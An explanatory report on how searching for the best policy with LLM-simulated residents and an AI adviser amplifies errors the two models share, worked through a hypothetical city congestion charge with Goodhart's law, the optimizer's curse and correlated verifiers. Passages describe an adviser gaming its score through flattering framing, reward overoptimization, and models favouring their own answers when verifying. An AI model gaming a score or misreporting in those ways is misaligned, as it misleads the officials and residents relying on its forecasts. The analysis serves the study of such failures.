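# How searching for the best policy amplifies errors shared by AI advisers and simulated populations

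## Why an adviser and a simulated population can be wrong about the same policies

A simulated population is a set of artificial people whose answers stand in for those of real people. Researchers usually build one with a large language model, a program that learns to predict text by training on vast amounts of it. They describe a person to the model (age, income, neighborhood, commute), ask how that person would answer a question, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions.

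A government considering a carbon tax could use a simulated population to predict whether people will drive less or just pay the tax. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) explains that older statistical models extrapolate poorly to policies without precedent, and that older simulations of individuals need an expert to write the rules of behavior beforehand. A language model appears to have learned such rules already, because its training text contains so much of what people write about their own decisions.

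Simulated people also cost little to survey, so an AI system can test hundreds of policies on them instead of one and recommend the policy that does best. The simulated people will be wrong about some of those policies, and the search may pick one of them. If the system running the search learned from the same text as the simulated people, or was built from the same model, it may overrate that policy too.

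### A city designs a congestion charge

Suppose a city has decided to charge drivers for entering its center but still has to set the price, the exemptions and the rebate, which is the share of revenue returned to residents. An AI system, the *adviser*, drafts versions of the charge. A language model, the *simulator*, simulates whether each of 1,000 residents approves of each version. The adviser then recommends the version with the highest approval.

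Each version is a *candidate policy*. Its *simulated score* is the share of simulated residents who approve of it, and its *true value* is the share of real residents who would approve if the city adopted it. Other studies score welfare, such as income, instead of approval. *Search strength* means how hard the adviser optimizes the score. Five prices, eight combinations of exemptions and four rebates make 160 versions, and scoring all of them is a stronger search than scoring five. The search is stronger still if the adviser redrafts the leading versions over many rounds or trains against the score.

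Researchers have already built much of this setup. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) had language models stand in for Chicago's 77 community areas and vote on 27 transit policies, which covered every combination of three fares, three sales-tax rates and three driver fees. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a package with the lowest fare ($0.75), a 1 percent sales tax and a driver fee of $0.50 per trip won all ten rounds of ranked voting. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that package won four rounds, and a version with half the sales tax won the other six. The researchers compared the votes with a conventional travel model, not with the views of Chicagoans, so the study doesn't show which package residents would prefer. It also didn't include an adviser that drafts proposals. *LLM Economist* (2025) comes closer, with a tax planner that runs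 on the same 8-billion-parameter model as its simulated taxpayers.

True value has to be defined for a specific date and an exact question. New York started charging most drivers $9 to enter lower Manhattan on January 5, 2025. According to Streetsblog Massachusetts' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026), a Siena College poll taken the month before found 29 percent of the state's voters in favor and 51 percent against. By March the statewide figures were 33 and 40 percent, and city voters favored keeping the toll by 42 to 35 percent. A simulator that matched opinion perfectly in December would have been wrong by March.

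The wording of the question matters as much. In a Boston poll, 69 percent of respondents said they would not pay to drive downtown, but as Streetsblog Massachusetts points out, many of them may already take the train, so their answer doesn't show whether they support the policy. For the imaginary city, true value means approval among all residents one year after the charge begins.

### The versions that nobody tries

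A city can run only one version of the charge at a time. In New York, for example, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the region's transit, modeled several toll scenarios in advance. Streetsblog NYC (2023) reported that in one of them, a peak toll of $13.20 with free entry between midnight and 6 a.m. would raise $1.07 billion a year and cut vehicles entering the zone by 17 percent. The authorities first approved a $15 toll. Governor Kathy Hochul then lowered it to $9 because $15 was "just too high in this economic climate," as BK Reader's *Governor Revives NYC Congestion Pricing With $9 Toll* (2024) quoted her. Like the imaginary city, New York also considered who should pay less, and the MTA offers low-income drivers half off after their first ten trips in a month, exemptions for people whose disabilities keep them off transit, and a tax credit for poorer residents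 of the zone.

The outcome of that one combination is on record. AmNewYork's *Congestion pricing* reported from MTA figures that about 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a drop of 11 percent. No one can ever observe the outcome of a $15 toll in 2025. The toll is due to reach $15 by 2031, according to amNewYork, but drivers will have had six years to get used to paying by then, so their reaction won't show how New Yorkers would have responded to $15 at the start.

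The city can compare a score with a real outcome only for the version it adopts. That version has the highest score, which is also the score most likely to be too high (statisticians call this the optimizer's curse). The city learns almost nothing about the other 159 versions. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) concludes that comparing predictions with outcomes, the standard test in machine learning, does not work for simulated policies because most of the outcomes never happen. This is slightly too strong, since the city does get one comparison.

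Because a city can learn so little from outcomes, it might ask the adviser for a second opinion. The usefulness of that opinion depends on where the adviser's beliefs came from.

### How two models acquire the same errors

Two models have *shared lineage* when they have training data, a base model, or the method and feedback of their tuning in common. The component-sharing hypothesis is that shared lineage makes models fail alike. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites, as support, work by Bommasani and colleagues, who examined whether separate systems built on shared components reject the same individuals. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes models with common components as more likely to give correlated outputs. An adviser and a simulator can share components in several ways, and more than one may well apply to the same pair.

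An adviser and a simulated population can share errors because nearly all large models learn from the public internet, where some people write far more than others. If few home-care aides post about driving to a 5 a.m. shift, both models have little evidence for estimating how a toll would affect them. Luo and colleagues add that models tend to fill such gaps with stereotypes, and that the historical records one might use to check them often reflect past discrimination.

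Buying the two models from different companies does not remove the overlap. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found them strongly correlated (0.77 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation). He suggests overlapping web text, similar preference tuning and similar architecture as causes, but his study could not separate their effects.

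Training a large general model is expensive, so a developer typically trains one and then adapts copies of it. One copy may become a policy adviser and another a panel of simulated residents. Both keep what the base model learned about commuters, except where later training overwrites it. *LLM Economist* is the extreme case because it uses one model in both roles.

**Similar preference tuning.** After the initial training, developers usually ask people to rate a model's answers and then train it toward the answers they like. Raters may prefer agreeable, hopeful answers. If a simulator and an adviser both learn this leaning, the simulated residents emphasize the benefits of a toll and the adviser finds the plan promising. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave positive reasons for its votes in every Chicago community, including the poor ones. They wonder whether the model had seen too much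 promotional language or too few accounts from marginalized neighborhoods, and note that tuning for agreeable output would also fit the pattern. However, Claude 3.5 gave neutral or negative reasons in nearly a third of cases, so tuning does not give all models the same leaning.

An adviser and a simulated population may share errors because one model was trained on the other's output. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects later judgments. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained one copy of a small model on each set of answers, and then asked GPT-4o and Gemini which copy did better on new questions. Each favored the copy trained on its own answers. On average across both judges and two sets of questions, the win rate a judge gave that copy was 23.6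 percent higher, in relative terms, than the mean of the two judges' rates for it.

The bias was still about 20 percent when a small model learned from another small model that had learned from the judge. It fell to 8.9 percent when the judge and the model that wrote the answers were different but closely related, and to 2.8 percent when they were more distantly related models from the same company. One pairing, GPT-4o with Meta's Llama 3.3, showed almost no bias.

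These judges rated answers to general questions rather than forecasting approval of a toll, so the percentages do not transfer to policy advice. The ordering, with more favor for more closely related models, is more likely to transfer. Li and colleagues also found that the bias was larger on subjective questions than on mathematical ones, and that it vanished when the small model saw a few sample answers in its prompt without training on them. Both results are relevant to policy advice, and the second implies a difference between an adviser that only reads the simulator's reports and one trained on them.

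### Errors that change the choice and errors that do not

Many of the errors that adviser and simulator share will do no harm to the recommendation. Write V(p) for the true value of policy p, S(p) for its simulated score, and e(p) for the simulator's error, so that S(p) = V(p) + e(p). For two policies p and q,

S(p) − S(q) = [V(p) − V(q)] + [e(p) − e(q)].

If the error is equal for all policies, the second bracket is zero and the ranking is correct. A simulator that puts every version eight points too high still ranks the best one first. The poll a year later will come in below the prediction, and the city may have been misled about whether any version could win a majority, but no other version would have served it better. An error that varies between policies, however, reverses the order of two versions whenever e(p) − e(q) is larger than q's true lead over p.

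All the figures below are invented. Suppose a fifth of the city's residents drive to early shifts before the buses start and rarely write online. Version A charges $15 with no exemptions and pays everyone a generous rebate at the end of the year. Version B charges $9, exempts early-morning trips and pays a small rebate. Under A, someone who drives in on 240 days a year pays $3,600, far more than the rebate returns. The simulator has little text by these early-shift drivers, so it gives them the opinions of office workers who could take the train.

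| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Early-shift drivers (20%), real approval | 10% | 50% |
| Early-shift drivers, simulated approval | 50% | 50% |
| Other residents (80%), real and simulated | 60% | 55% |
| **True value** | **50%** | **54%** |
| **Simulated score** | **58%** | **54%** |

The adviser recommends A, but the city would have been happier with B. The simulator's score for B is exactly right, so if the city had tested the simulator on B beforehand, the simulator would have passed and the city would have trusted it on A.

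Adopting A doesn't show whether it was the better choice either. Suppose a poll a year later finds 50 percent approval where the simulator predicted 58. The simulator may overestimate approval of every version by eight points, in which case B would have reached only 46 percent and A was the right choice. Or it may overestimate approval of A alone, in which case B would have reached 54 percent. The citywide figure is consistent with both explanations. A breakdown by working hours would give a strong hint, provided someone thought to ask about them.

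Errors that vary with price occur in practice. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked about 1,000 Americans whether they would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices between zero and twice the normal level, and put the same questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. People's demand fell as the price rose, while the simulated shoppers' demand first rose and then fell. The likely reason, based on further prompts, is that the model treated a higher price as a sign that rival products also cost more and that the shopper had paid more last time. Those assumptions are sensible in a real store, where prices move together, but wrong in an experiment that changes only one price. A model might similarly treat a $15 toll as a sign of a richer city with better trains, but the grocery experiment did not test this.

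Some of this error comes from how the question is asked. When Gui and Toubia told the models that the price had been drawn at random, accuracy improved for every model they tried, by 1 to more than 60 percent. GPT-4o-mini's average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Also training it on the survey answers reduced the error to 0.11, even for kinds of product not in the training data.

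A good match on averages does little to rule out errors of this sort. A simulation can match an average while being wrong about early-shift drivers, who are a minority in it but are hit hardest by a congestion charge. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) reports that earlier studies found simulated survey answers that agreed with broad averages but varied too little from person to person and showed demographic bias. Drawing on an experiment about affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) warns against treating a model's answers as a substitute for affected residents just because one pooled result agrees.

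### The question about harder search

The adviser also has an error about each policy. The part it has in common with the simulator is the *shared error*, and the part that only one model has is that model's *separate error*. If the adviser's training text covered early shifts well, the adviser might object to version A despite the score of 58. If it learned from the same text as the simulator, it may endorse A for the same bad reason, and their agreement will look to the city like two independent opinions.

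So far the adviser has compared two versions, but it could compare 160 or 10,000, or keep redrafting for a week. Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, suggests that searching harder makes shared errors worse, but "worse" can mean several things. The *overstatement*, which is the simulated score of the chosen policy minus its true value, can grow. Residents can end up with a policy they like less than the one a weaker search would have found. The adviser can also become less likely to notice the mistake.

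The overstatement can grow even when the search finds a policy with a higher true value. Suppose the longer search finds a version C with a simulated score of 70 and a true value of 55. The overstatement has grown from 8 points to 15, but more residents approve of C than of A or B.

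## What search does to an imperfect score

The longer search that found version C left residents better off, even though it gave the city a less accurate estimate of how many would approve. Whether a city can expect that result again depends on the kind of errors the simulator makes. The adviser's own beliefs don't matter yet, because it only ranks policies by simulated score and recommends the top one.

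### Why the winning score is too high

In 1984 Harrison and March used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between the result of a choice and what the chooser expected. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that people who always pick the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

Their simplest example has three options, each worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a random error from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of one. Any single estimate is zero on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. That average rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

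The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in two comparisons. Let p be the policy with the highest simulated score and q the policy with the highest true value. Then

S(p) − V(p) ≥ S(p) − V(q) ≥ S(q) − V(q).

The left inequality holds because no policy has a higher true value than q, and the right one holds because no policy has a higher score than p. If the estimates are unbiased, S(q) − V(q) is zero on average, so the average overstatement of p is at least zero. The errors don't have to be normally distributed or independent of each other.

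The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that if the three true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the chooser finds the best option 73 percent of the time and the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92 percent and 0.21. The curse also weakens when the estimates for different options tend to be wrong in the same direction. Versions of the congestion charge with the same price probably have similar errors, so comparing 160 versions inflates the top score less than comparing 160 unrelated policies would.

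Only part of a simulator's error is random in Smith and Winkler's sense. With 1,000 simulated residents, an approval share near 50 percent varies by about 1.6 points from one run to the next, and the city can remove most of that variation by averaging repeated runs. The rest comes from what the model learned and recurs in every run. For that part, "unbiased" has to mean that the errors average out across candidate policies. Even if they do, the search still favors policies the model overrates.

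Rerunning a simulator won't expose such errors, and some more careful checks can miss them too. A common precaution with historical data is to choose a policy using a model fitted to one half of the data and evaluate it with a model fitted to the other half. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that this works if the estimates are unbiased but can fail badly if they aren't. In their simulation of refugee matching, standard methods estimated gains of around 60 percent where the true gain was zero. Biased estimates are hard to avoid because simple models leave things out, and flexible ones usually include a penalty that pulls their predictions toward zero where data are scarce.

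### What a longer search gains

Suppose that true value varies across candidate policies with a normal distribution of variance 1, that the simulator's error does the same, and that the two are independent. The score is their sum, so its variance is 2. When a policy scores well above average, value and error are equally likely sources of the excess, and on average each contributes half:

E[V | S] = S/2.

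The winning score rises with the number of policies searched. The highest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24, and the highest of a million averages 4.86. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so the average winning scores are 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. On average, half of each winning score is true value, about 1.1, 2.3 and 3.4, and the other half is overstatement.

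For a city, these units could be percentage points of approval. In the table's invented example, the average draft of the charge would have 45 percent approval, and true approval and the simulator's error would each have a standard deviation of four points.

| Candidates compared | Simulated score of the winner | True value of the winner | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.7% | 49.4% | 51.2% |
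| 1,000 | 63.3% | 54.2% | 58.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 72.5% | 58.8% | 64.5% |

Of the winning policies, residents most like the one from the longest search, although its score is the most inflated. Gelman (2026) likewise explains in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad choice. Still, the estimate can mislead a city deciding whether to adopt any charge at all. For example, the winner of a search over ten candidates has majority support in the simulation but, on average, falls just short of a majority among real residents.

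The last column shows how much true approval the city loses by relying on the simulator. With ten candidates, the winner is 1.8 points worse than the best of them, and with a million the gap is 5.7 points. Search also has diminishing returns. The first thousand candidates raise true approval by nine points, and the next 999,000 add less than five.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general limit. If extreme errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution, the score of the highest-scoring of K candidates overstates its true value by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant error, where v measures the spread of the errors. The limit also holds if an adviser redrafts its proposals after seeing earlier scores, provided the new drafts' errors still average zero. This condition is easy to break. An adviser that has seen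 that simulated residents overrate rebates will write drafts with larger rebates, and the scores of those drafts will tend to be too high even before the adviser chooses among them.

### Four ways a score can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of failure under Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

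*Regressional* failure is the optimizer's curse. The score is imperfectly correlated with the true value, so selecting for a high score selects partly for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Version C of the congestion charge is another example.

In an *extremal* failure, the search leaves the range in which score and value are correlated. Suppose the simulator's training text discusses tolls of $5 to $25, and within that range people prefer plans with larger rebates. A long search might arrive at a $90 toll with a rebate of several thousand dollars. The simulated residents rate this plan highly, but real ones doubt that the city will send the checks. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because the search leaves the familiar range only when it optimizes hard.

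A *causal* failure happens when the search changes something that goes along with approval but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a scoring model that learns to give higher scores to long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, popular plans for the charge might usually come with a thick consultation report, because careful governments both consult widely and design good plans. Attaching such a report to a bad plan may then raise its score without winning over any drivers. GPT-4o-mini's misreading of high prices in the grocery experiment was a related mistake.

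An *adversarial* failure requires a person or an AI that games the score. A taxi company that knows how the city chooses could flood local forums with praise for taxi exemptions, hoping that the next simulator will be trained on it. An adviser trained against simulated approval could also learn to raise the score by calling a $15 toll a "clean air contribution", though drivers would still pay $15. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the patterns they measured might not hold for stronger models.

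All four mechanisms matter more as search gets stronger, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant consider them especially important for AI. But in the table above, stronger search still made residents better off when the error was purely regressional, and this result depended on the shape of the errors.

### When the search gains nothing

Under a normal distribution, an error more than five standard deviations too high occurs only about once in 3.5 million cases. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so very large errors remain plausible. Height has thin tails, so two strangers with an unusually large combined height are probably both tall. But wealth has heavy tails, so if two strangers together own a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

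In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply this reasoning to a score made of true value plus error. They assume that the two are independent, true value has a finite average, and the error has a heavy tail while the tail of true value is much thinner. True value is then hardly ever enormous, so an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error. If the city accepts only policies that score above a threshold, and keeps raising that threshold, the average true value of the policies that pass falls back to the average of all candidates, which is what the city would get by picking at random. If the error's tail is thin enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the policies that pass instead rises without limit.

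A rare flaw in the simulator can have much the same effect. Suppose that in the city from the table, one draft in 10,000 also contains some feature that makes 95 percent of the simulated residents approve, whatever the plan's merits. With ten candidates, the flaw hardly matters. With 1,000, a flawed draft wins about one time in ten, and the winner's expected true approval is 53 percent instead of 54. It falls to 49 percent with 10,000 candidates and to 45 percent with a million, which is no better than a random draft.

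The longer search therefore loses the gains from the shorter one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds a related reversal. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score is associated with a lower true value among the highest-scoring policies.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for limiting the search as a safeguard, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The same uncertainty makes it hard to choose the limit. Even if the city could test 1,000 random drafts on real residents, nine times out of ten the sample would include no flawed draft.

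When developers train a model against a score, they usually try to limit the damage by penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. The trained model behaves like the original nearly all the time, but in a fraction c/t of cases it produces an output that scores above t, which raises the average score by roughly c. As t grows, these outputs become rarer and the penalty shrinks toward zero, however large c is. An adviser trained this way would almost always write ordinary proposals, but very rarely it would write one with an extremely high score. Its average score could be enormous while the average true value of its proposals was no better than before. Unlike the threshold result, the part of the proof about the score and the penalty doesn't require value and error to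 be independent.

The evidence on whether real scores have heavy tails is limited but mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate a text. The distribution of scores across tens of thousands of texts looked mostly normal, though one set was ambiguous. When the researchers deliberately searched for texts with extreme scores, they found only small gains. They caution that future reward models may behave differently. A voter simulator is also a different kind of scorer, so its tails could be heavier or thinner.

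Approval scores have a maximum, which Kwa and colleagues note prevents the catastrophic result, since that result requires scores that can grow without limit. A score in dollars of welfare has no natural maximum. But even with bounded scores, the flawed drafts in the example spoiled the search. They never scored above 95 percent, but their scores were still higher than a draft could reach through real merit plus ordinary error.

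### When the search does damage

In these examples, the worst outcome was a policy no better than a random draft. A search over random drafts can't do worse than that on average if the error is independent of true value. When two drafts have equal errors, the one residents like more gets the higher score, so being a better policy never hurts a draft's chance of being chosen. The search can leave residents worse off on average than a random choice only if the simulator overrates policies that are bad for them more than policies that are good for them.

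Leaving something out of the score can have this effect. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an optimizer whose score covers only some of the things people value, when resources are limited. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarizes their result as showing that, under certain assumptions, optimizing such a score can be arbitrarily bad. The main reason is that the score gives no credit for preserving what it omits, so the optimizer will take resources from an omitted good whenever doing so raises the score even slightly.

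For example, suppose the city divides the revenue from its charge between rebates and night buses. Residents value both, but the simulator was trained on so little writing by people who work nights that the buses don't affect its score. If x percent of the revenue goes to rebates and the rest to buses, the score is log x, and true value, measured here as welfare, is log x + log(100 − x). With logarithms, extra money matters most where there is little of it.

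| Revenue spent on rebates | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.996 | 7.378 |
| 50% | 3.912 | 7.824 |
| 90% | 4.500 | 6.802 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 4.595 |
| 99.9% | 4.604 | 2.302 |

The search improves both score and welfare until it reaches an even split. Beyond that point, welfare falls by more with each gain in score. The final step raises the score by less than 0.01 and lowers true value by about 2.3. A city that checked only the beginning of the search would conclude that score and welfare rise together. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall with language models.

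This argument depends on several assumptions. Rebates and buses must compete for the same money, and the search must be able to divide it in any proportion. For the loss to be unlimited, the omitted good must also become unboundedly valuable as it runs out. Approval can't fall below zero, so if the city measures true value as approval, its loss could be large but not unlimited. The city could also limit the damage by forbidding any cut to current bus service, but it would have to think of the buses first, in which case it could have included them in the score. A general limit on how far any policy may depart from current services would protect some goods that nobody thought to list, but it would also rule out some good policies.

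### Shrinking the winning score

The standard correction for the optimizer's curse is to move each score back toward what the city would have expected before seeing it. Smith and Winkler propose doing this with Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief about true values with the evidence from the estimates. For normal distributions the result is a simple formula. If m is the average true value of candidate policies, the corrected estimate is

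m + w(S − m), where w = (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of error).

In the city's table, both variances are 16 (four points squared), so w is one half. The winner of 1,000 candidates scored 63.3 percent against an average of 45. Its expected true approval is therefore 45 + 0.5 × 18.3, or about 54.2 percent. The formula doesn't include the number of candidates. If real approval of 63 percent is rare among drafts, a score of 63 is probably inflated whether the adviser compared ten drafts or a thousand.

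Shrinkage corrects the forecast without changing the ranking when every score is equally reliable, but it can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one version resembles charges in other cities and scores 56, and its error has a standard deviation of two points. Another version is entirely new and scores 62, but its error has a standard deviation of eight points. With the same average of 45 and the same spread of true values, the corrected estimates are 53.8 and 48.4, so the city should choose the familiar version.

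The formula only works if the city knows how large the simulator's errors are, which it can't learn from the scores. The scores of the thousand versions have a variance of 32, which is the variance of true value plus the variance of error. The corrected estimate for the winner is 61 percent if true value contributes 28 and error 4, but 47 percent if those contributions are reversed. That is the difference between a comfortable majority and a defeat, yet the simulated scores would look exactly alike in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the city needs an *external anchor*, a measurement of true value that doesn't come from the models it is checking. Surveys of real people about some of the versions could serve, if the answers were a fair guide to approval a year after the charge begins.

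Ben-Haim raises this difficulty for the Bayesian method in general, asking where the probabilities come from. He considers a method that measures how wrong a policy's score could be before the policy misses some minimum. If the city needs 50 percent approval, the familiar version's score can be off by three of its standard deviations and the new version's by only one and a half, so the familiar version is again the better choice. This method needs no prior, but the city still has to know how reliable the two scores are relative to each other.

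The right correction also depends on the city's goal. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between correcting the estimate for a selected winner and minimizing regret (the value lost by not choosing the best option), and shows that the best method varies with the goal. A city preparing a public forecast may therefore need a different correction from one choosing between two versions.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest kind to overcome and recommends Bayesian estimation to correct it. The other kinds are harder because the city must also know what sort of errors to expect. For example, if a flawed draft scores 95 percent, the formula with the same weight of one half would lower the estimate to 70 percent, but the draft's expected true approval is only 45 percent.

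## What changes when the adviser shares the simulator's errors

An adviser that only ranks policies by simulated score adds no information beyond the simulator's predictions. An adviser that makes its own predictions could propose policies it expects residents to like, review the policy that wins the search, or warn the city to stop searching when its predictions differ from the simulator's. This help is most useful when the adviser and the simulator are wrong about different policies.

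### Two models with part of their error in common

Keep the earlier assumptions, in which true value and the simulator's error each vary across candidate policies with a normal distribution of variance 1. The adviser now forms its own estimate of each policy, and the error in that estimate also has variance 1. Let r be the fraction of the error variance that the two models share. Then

simulator's error = √r · c + √(1 − r) · u

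adviser's error = √r · c + √(1 − r) · w

where c is the shared error, u and w are the separate errors, and all three are independent of each other and of true value. If r is 0, the models have no error in common. If r is 1, they give every policy the same estimate.

With these definitions, r is also the correlation between the two models' errors. Spiro's forecasting models would be near r = 0.8, though they predicted events, not the popularity of policies. The figures below are this report's own calculations from these assumptions.

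### When the adviser writes the proposals

Suppose the adviser proposes only policies it rates two standard deviations above average. Its ratings have a variance of 2, so each proposal has a rating of 2√2, or 2.83. On average, half of that is true value (1.41) and half is the adviser's error. The simulator repeats a fraction r of that error, so the simulator's score for a proposal averages 1.41 × (1 + r) before any further search.

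The simulator then scores 1,000 proposals and keeps the best. Among policies with the same adviser rating, true value has a variance of 1/2, the score has a variance of (1 − r)(3 + r)/2, and the covariance between them is (1 − r)/2. If m is the expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal draws (3.24), the winner averages

true value = √2 + m · √[(1 − r) / (2(3 + r))]

simulated score = √2 · (1 + r) + m · √[(1 − r)(3 + r) / 2].

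| Shared fraction r | Score, no search | True value, no search | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 5.38 | 2.74 | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 2.12 | 1.41 | 5.15 | 2.28 | 2.87 |
| 0.8 | 2.55 | 1.41 | 4.54 | 1.94 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the imaginary city, one unit equals four percentage points of approval, and the average draft has 45 percent approval. Without further search, a typical proposal has true approval of 50.7 percent. A simulator whose errors are separate from the adviser's gives the same figure on average, because nobody has yet selected proposals for its errors. A simulator that shares 80 percent of the adviser's error variance gives 55.2 percent, so shared error inflates scores even without further search.

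Strong search inflates the predictions even without shared error. At r = 0, the search creates the whole overstatement of 2.65. At r = 0.8, the overstatement is already 1.13 before the search, which adds only 1.47 because proposals with the same adviser rating differ much less in their scores. The total is 2.60, nearly the same as at r = 0, so a poll taken a year later would be between 10 and 11 points below the prediction in both cases. However, residents would have a policy with 52.8 percent approval at r = 0.8, compared with 56.0 percent at r = 0.

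Shared errors also make the mistake harder to see. At r = 0, the winner's simulated score is 10 points above the adviser's rating, which might make someone at city hall suspicious. At r = 0.8, the gap is 7 points, though the overstatement is almost the same. If the models are identical, the overstatement falls to 1.41, but only because the simulator gives every proposal the same score and the choice is in effect random.

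A general result about selection explains the lost approval. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) proves that, for normal distributions, picking the highest-scoring candidate yields a fraction ρ of what a perfect scorer would gain, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. Among the adviser's proposals, ρ is 0.58 at r = 0 and 0.23 at r = 0.8. To match a perfect scorer choosing among ten proposals, the city would need about 160 proposals at r = 0 and tens of billions at r = 0.8.

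The size of this loss depends heavily on the assumption that every proposal has the same adviser rating. Suppose instead that the adviser forwards every draft it rates at least two standard deviations above average, so it looks through about 44,000 drafts to find 1,000 proposals. At r = 0, the winner's true value is then about 3.2 and the overstatement is 2.6. At r = 0.8, both are about 3.0. The city now loses less than one point of approval from the shared errors, and more of the harm is in the overstated forecast. The simulator still favors the proposals that the adviser rated highest, and these are better on average than the ones that barely passed.

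The calculation also assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent of a policy's true value. If both models overrate policies because those policies harm people the models have little data on, the loss could be much larger.

### When the adviser reviews the winner

The city could instead let the simulator search 1,000 random drafts and ask the adviser only about the winner. As in the previous section, the winner has a simulated score of 63.3 percent and true approval of 54.2 percent. If the adviser's errors are separate, its estimate also averages 54.2 percent, because the search selected only for the simulator's errors. At r = 0.8, the adviser's estimate averages 61.5 percent, which appears to confirm the simulator's forecast even though both are far too high.

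At r = 0.8, the adviser's estimate adds only a little information. With the simulator's score alone, the city's best forecast of true approval has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. An adviser with separate errors reduces it to 2.3 points, but one that shares 80 percent of its error variance with the simulator reduces it only to 2.75. The bigger danger is that the city treats the adviser's estimate as independent. Combining the two estimates, 63.3 and 61.5, with the formula for independent errors gives a forecast of 56.6 percent, while the correct formula gives 54.2 percent.

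When flaws are rare, it matters even more whether the reviewer shares the simulator's errors. In the earlier search of a million drafts, one draft in 10,000 had a feature that fooled the simulator. A reviewer that recognizes the feature can reject all hundred or so flawed drafts, which raises true approval from 45 percent to 58.8 percent. If the reviewer is fooled by the same feature, it approves the first flawed draft it sees, and true approval stays at 45 percent.

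Asking a reviewer several times does not solve this. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) studies a system that returns an answer only if all k checks accept it. In its main model, correct answers always pass, and each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check. The fraction of wrong answers that survive k checks is the average of α^k over all wrong answers. The survivors tend to be those with a high α, so each further check removes a smaller share of them.

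Han gives an example in which half the answers are correct, a wrong answer passes a check 30 percent of the time on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8 percent of the answers that passed five of them would be correct. With the correlation, the figure is 95.3 percent. If the reviewer always accepts some of the wrong answers, extra checks eventually stop helping. Suppose half of the city's proposals are bad and the adviser can never see what is wrong with a tenth of those. Even after many checks, about 9 percent of the proposals that pass will be bad.

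Han also shows that extra checks can make matters worse when the reviewer sometimes rejects good answers. His experiments use synthetic data, so they show how large the effect could be but not how large it is for real advisers. However, *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a related pattern for questions about medical images. The researchers gave six models wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written each one. Each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how persuasive each model's errors were in general.

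A city might also send the reviewer's objections back to the adviser for redrafting. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that this removes the errors a fixed reviewer can detect but leaves the others at their original level, unless fixing the first kind happens to reduce the others too. If that is right, after several rounds the reviewer could have no objections left to a toll that is still as bad for early-shift drivers as the first draft was.

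### Disagreement as a signal to stop

Suppose the city watches the gap between the two models' estimates of the current winner and stops the search when the gap becomes large. True value and shared error appear in both estimates, so subtracting one from the other removes both:

simulator's score − adviser's estimate = √(1 − r) · (u − w).

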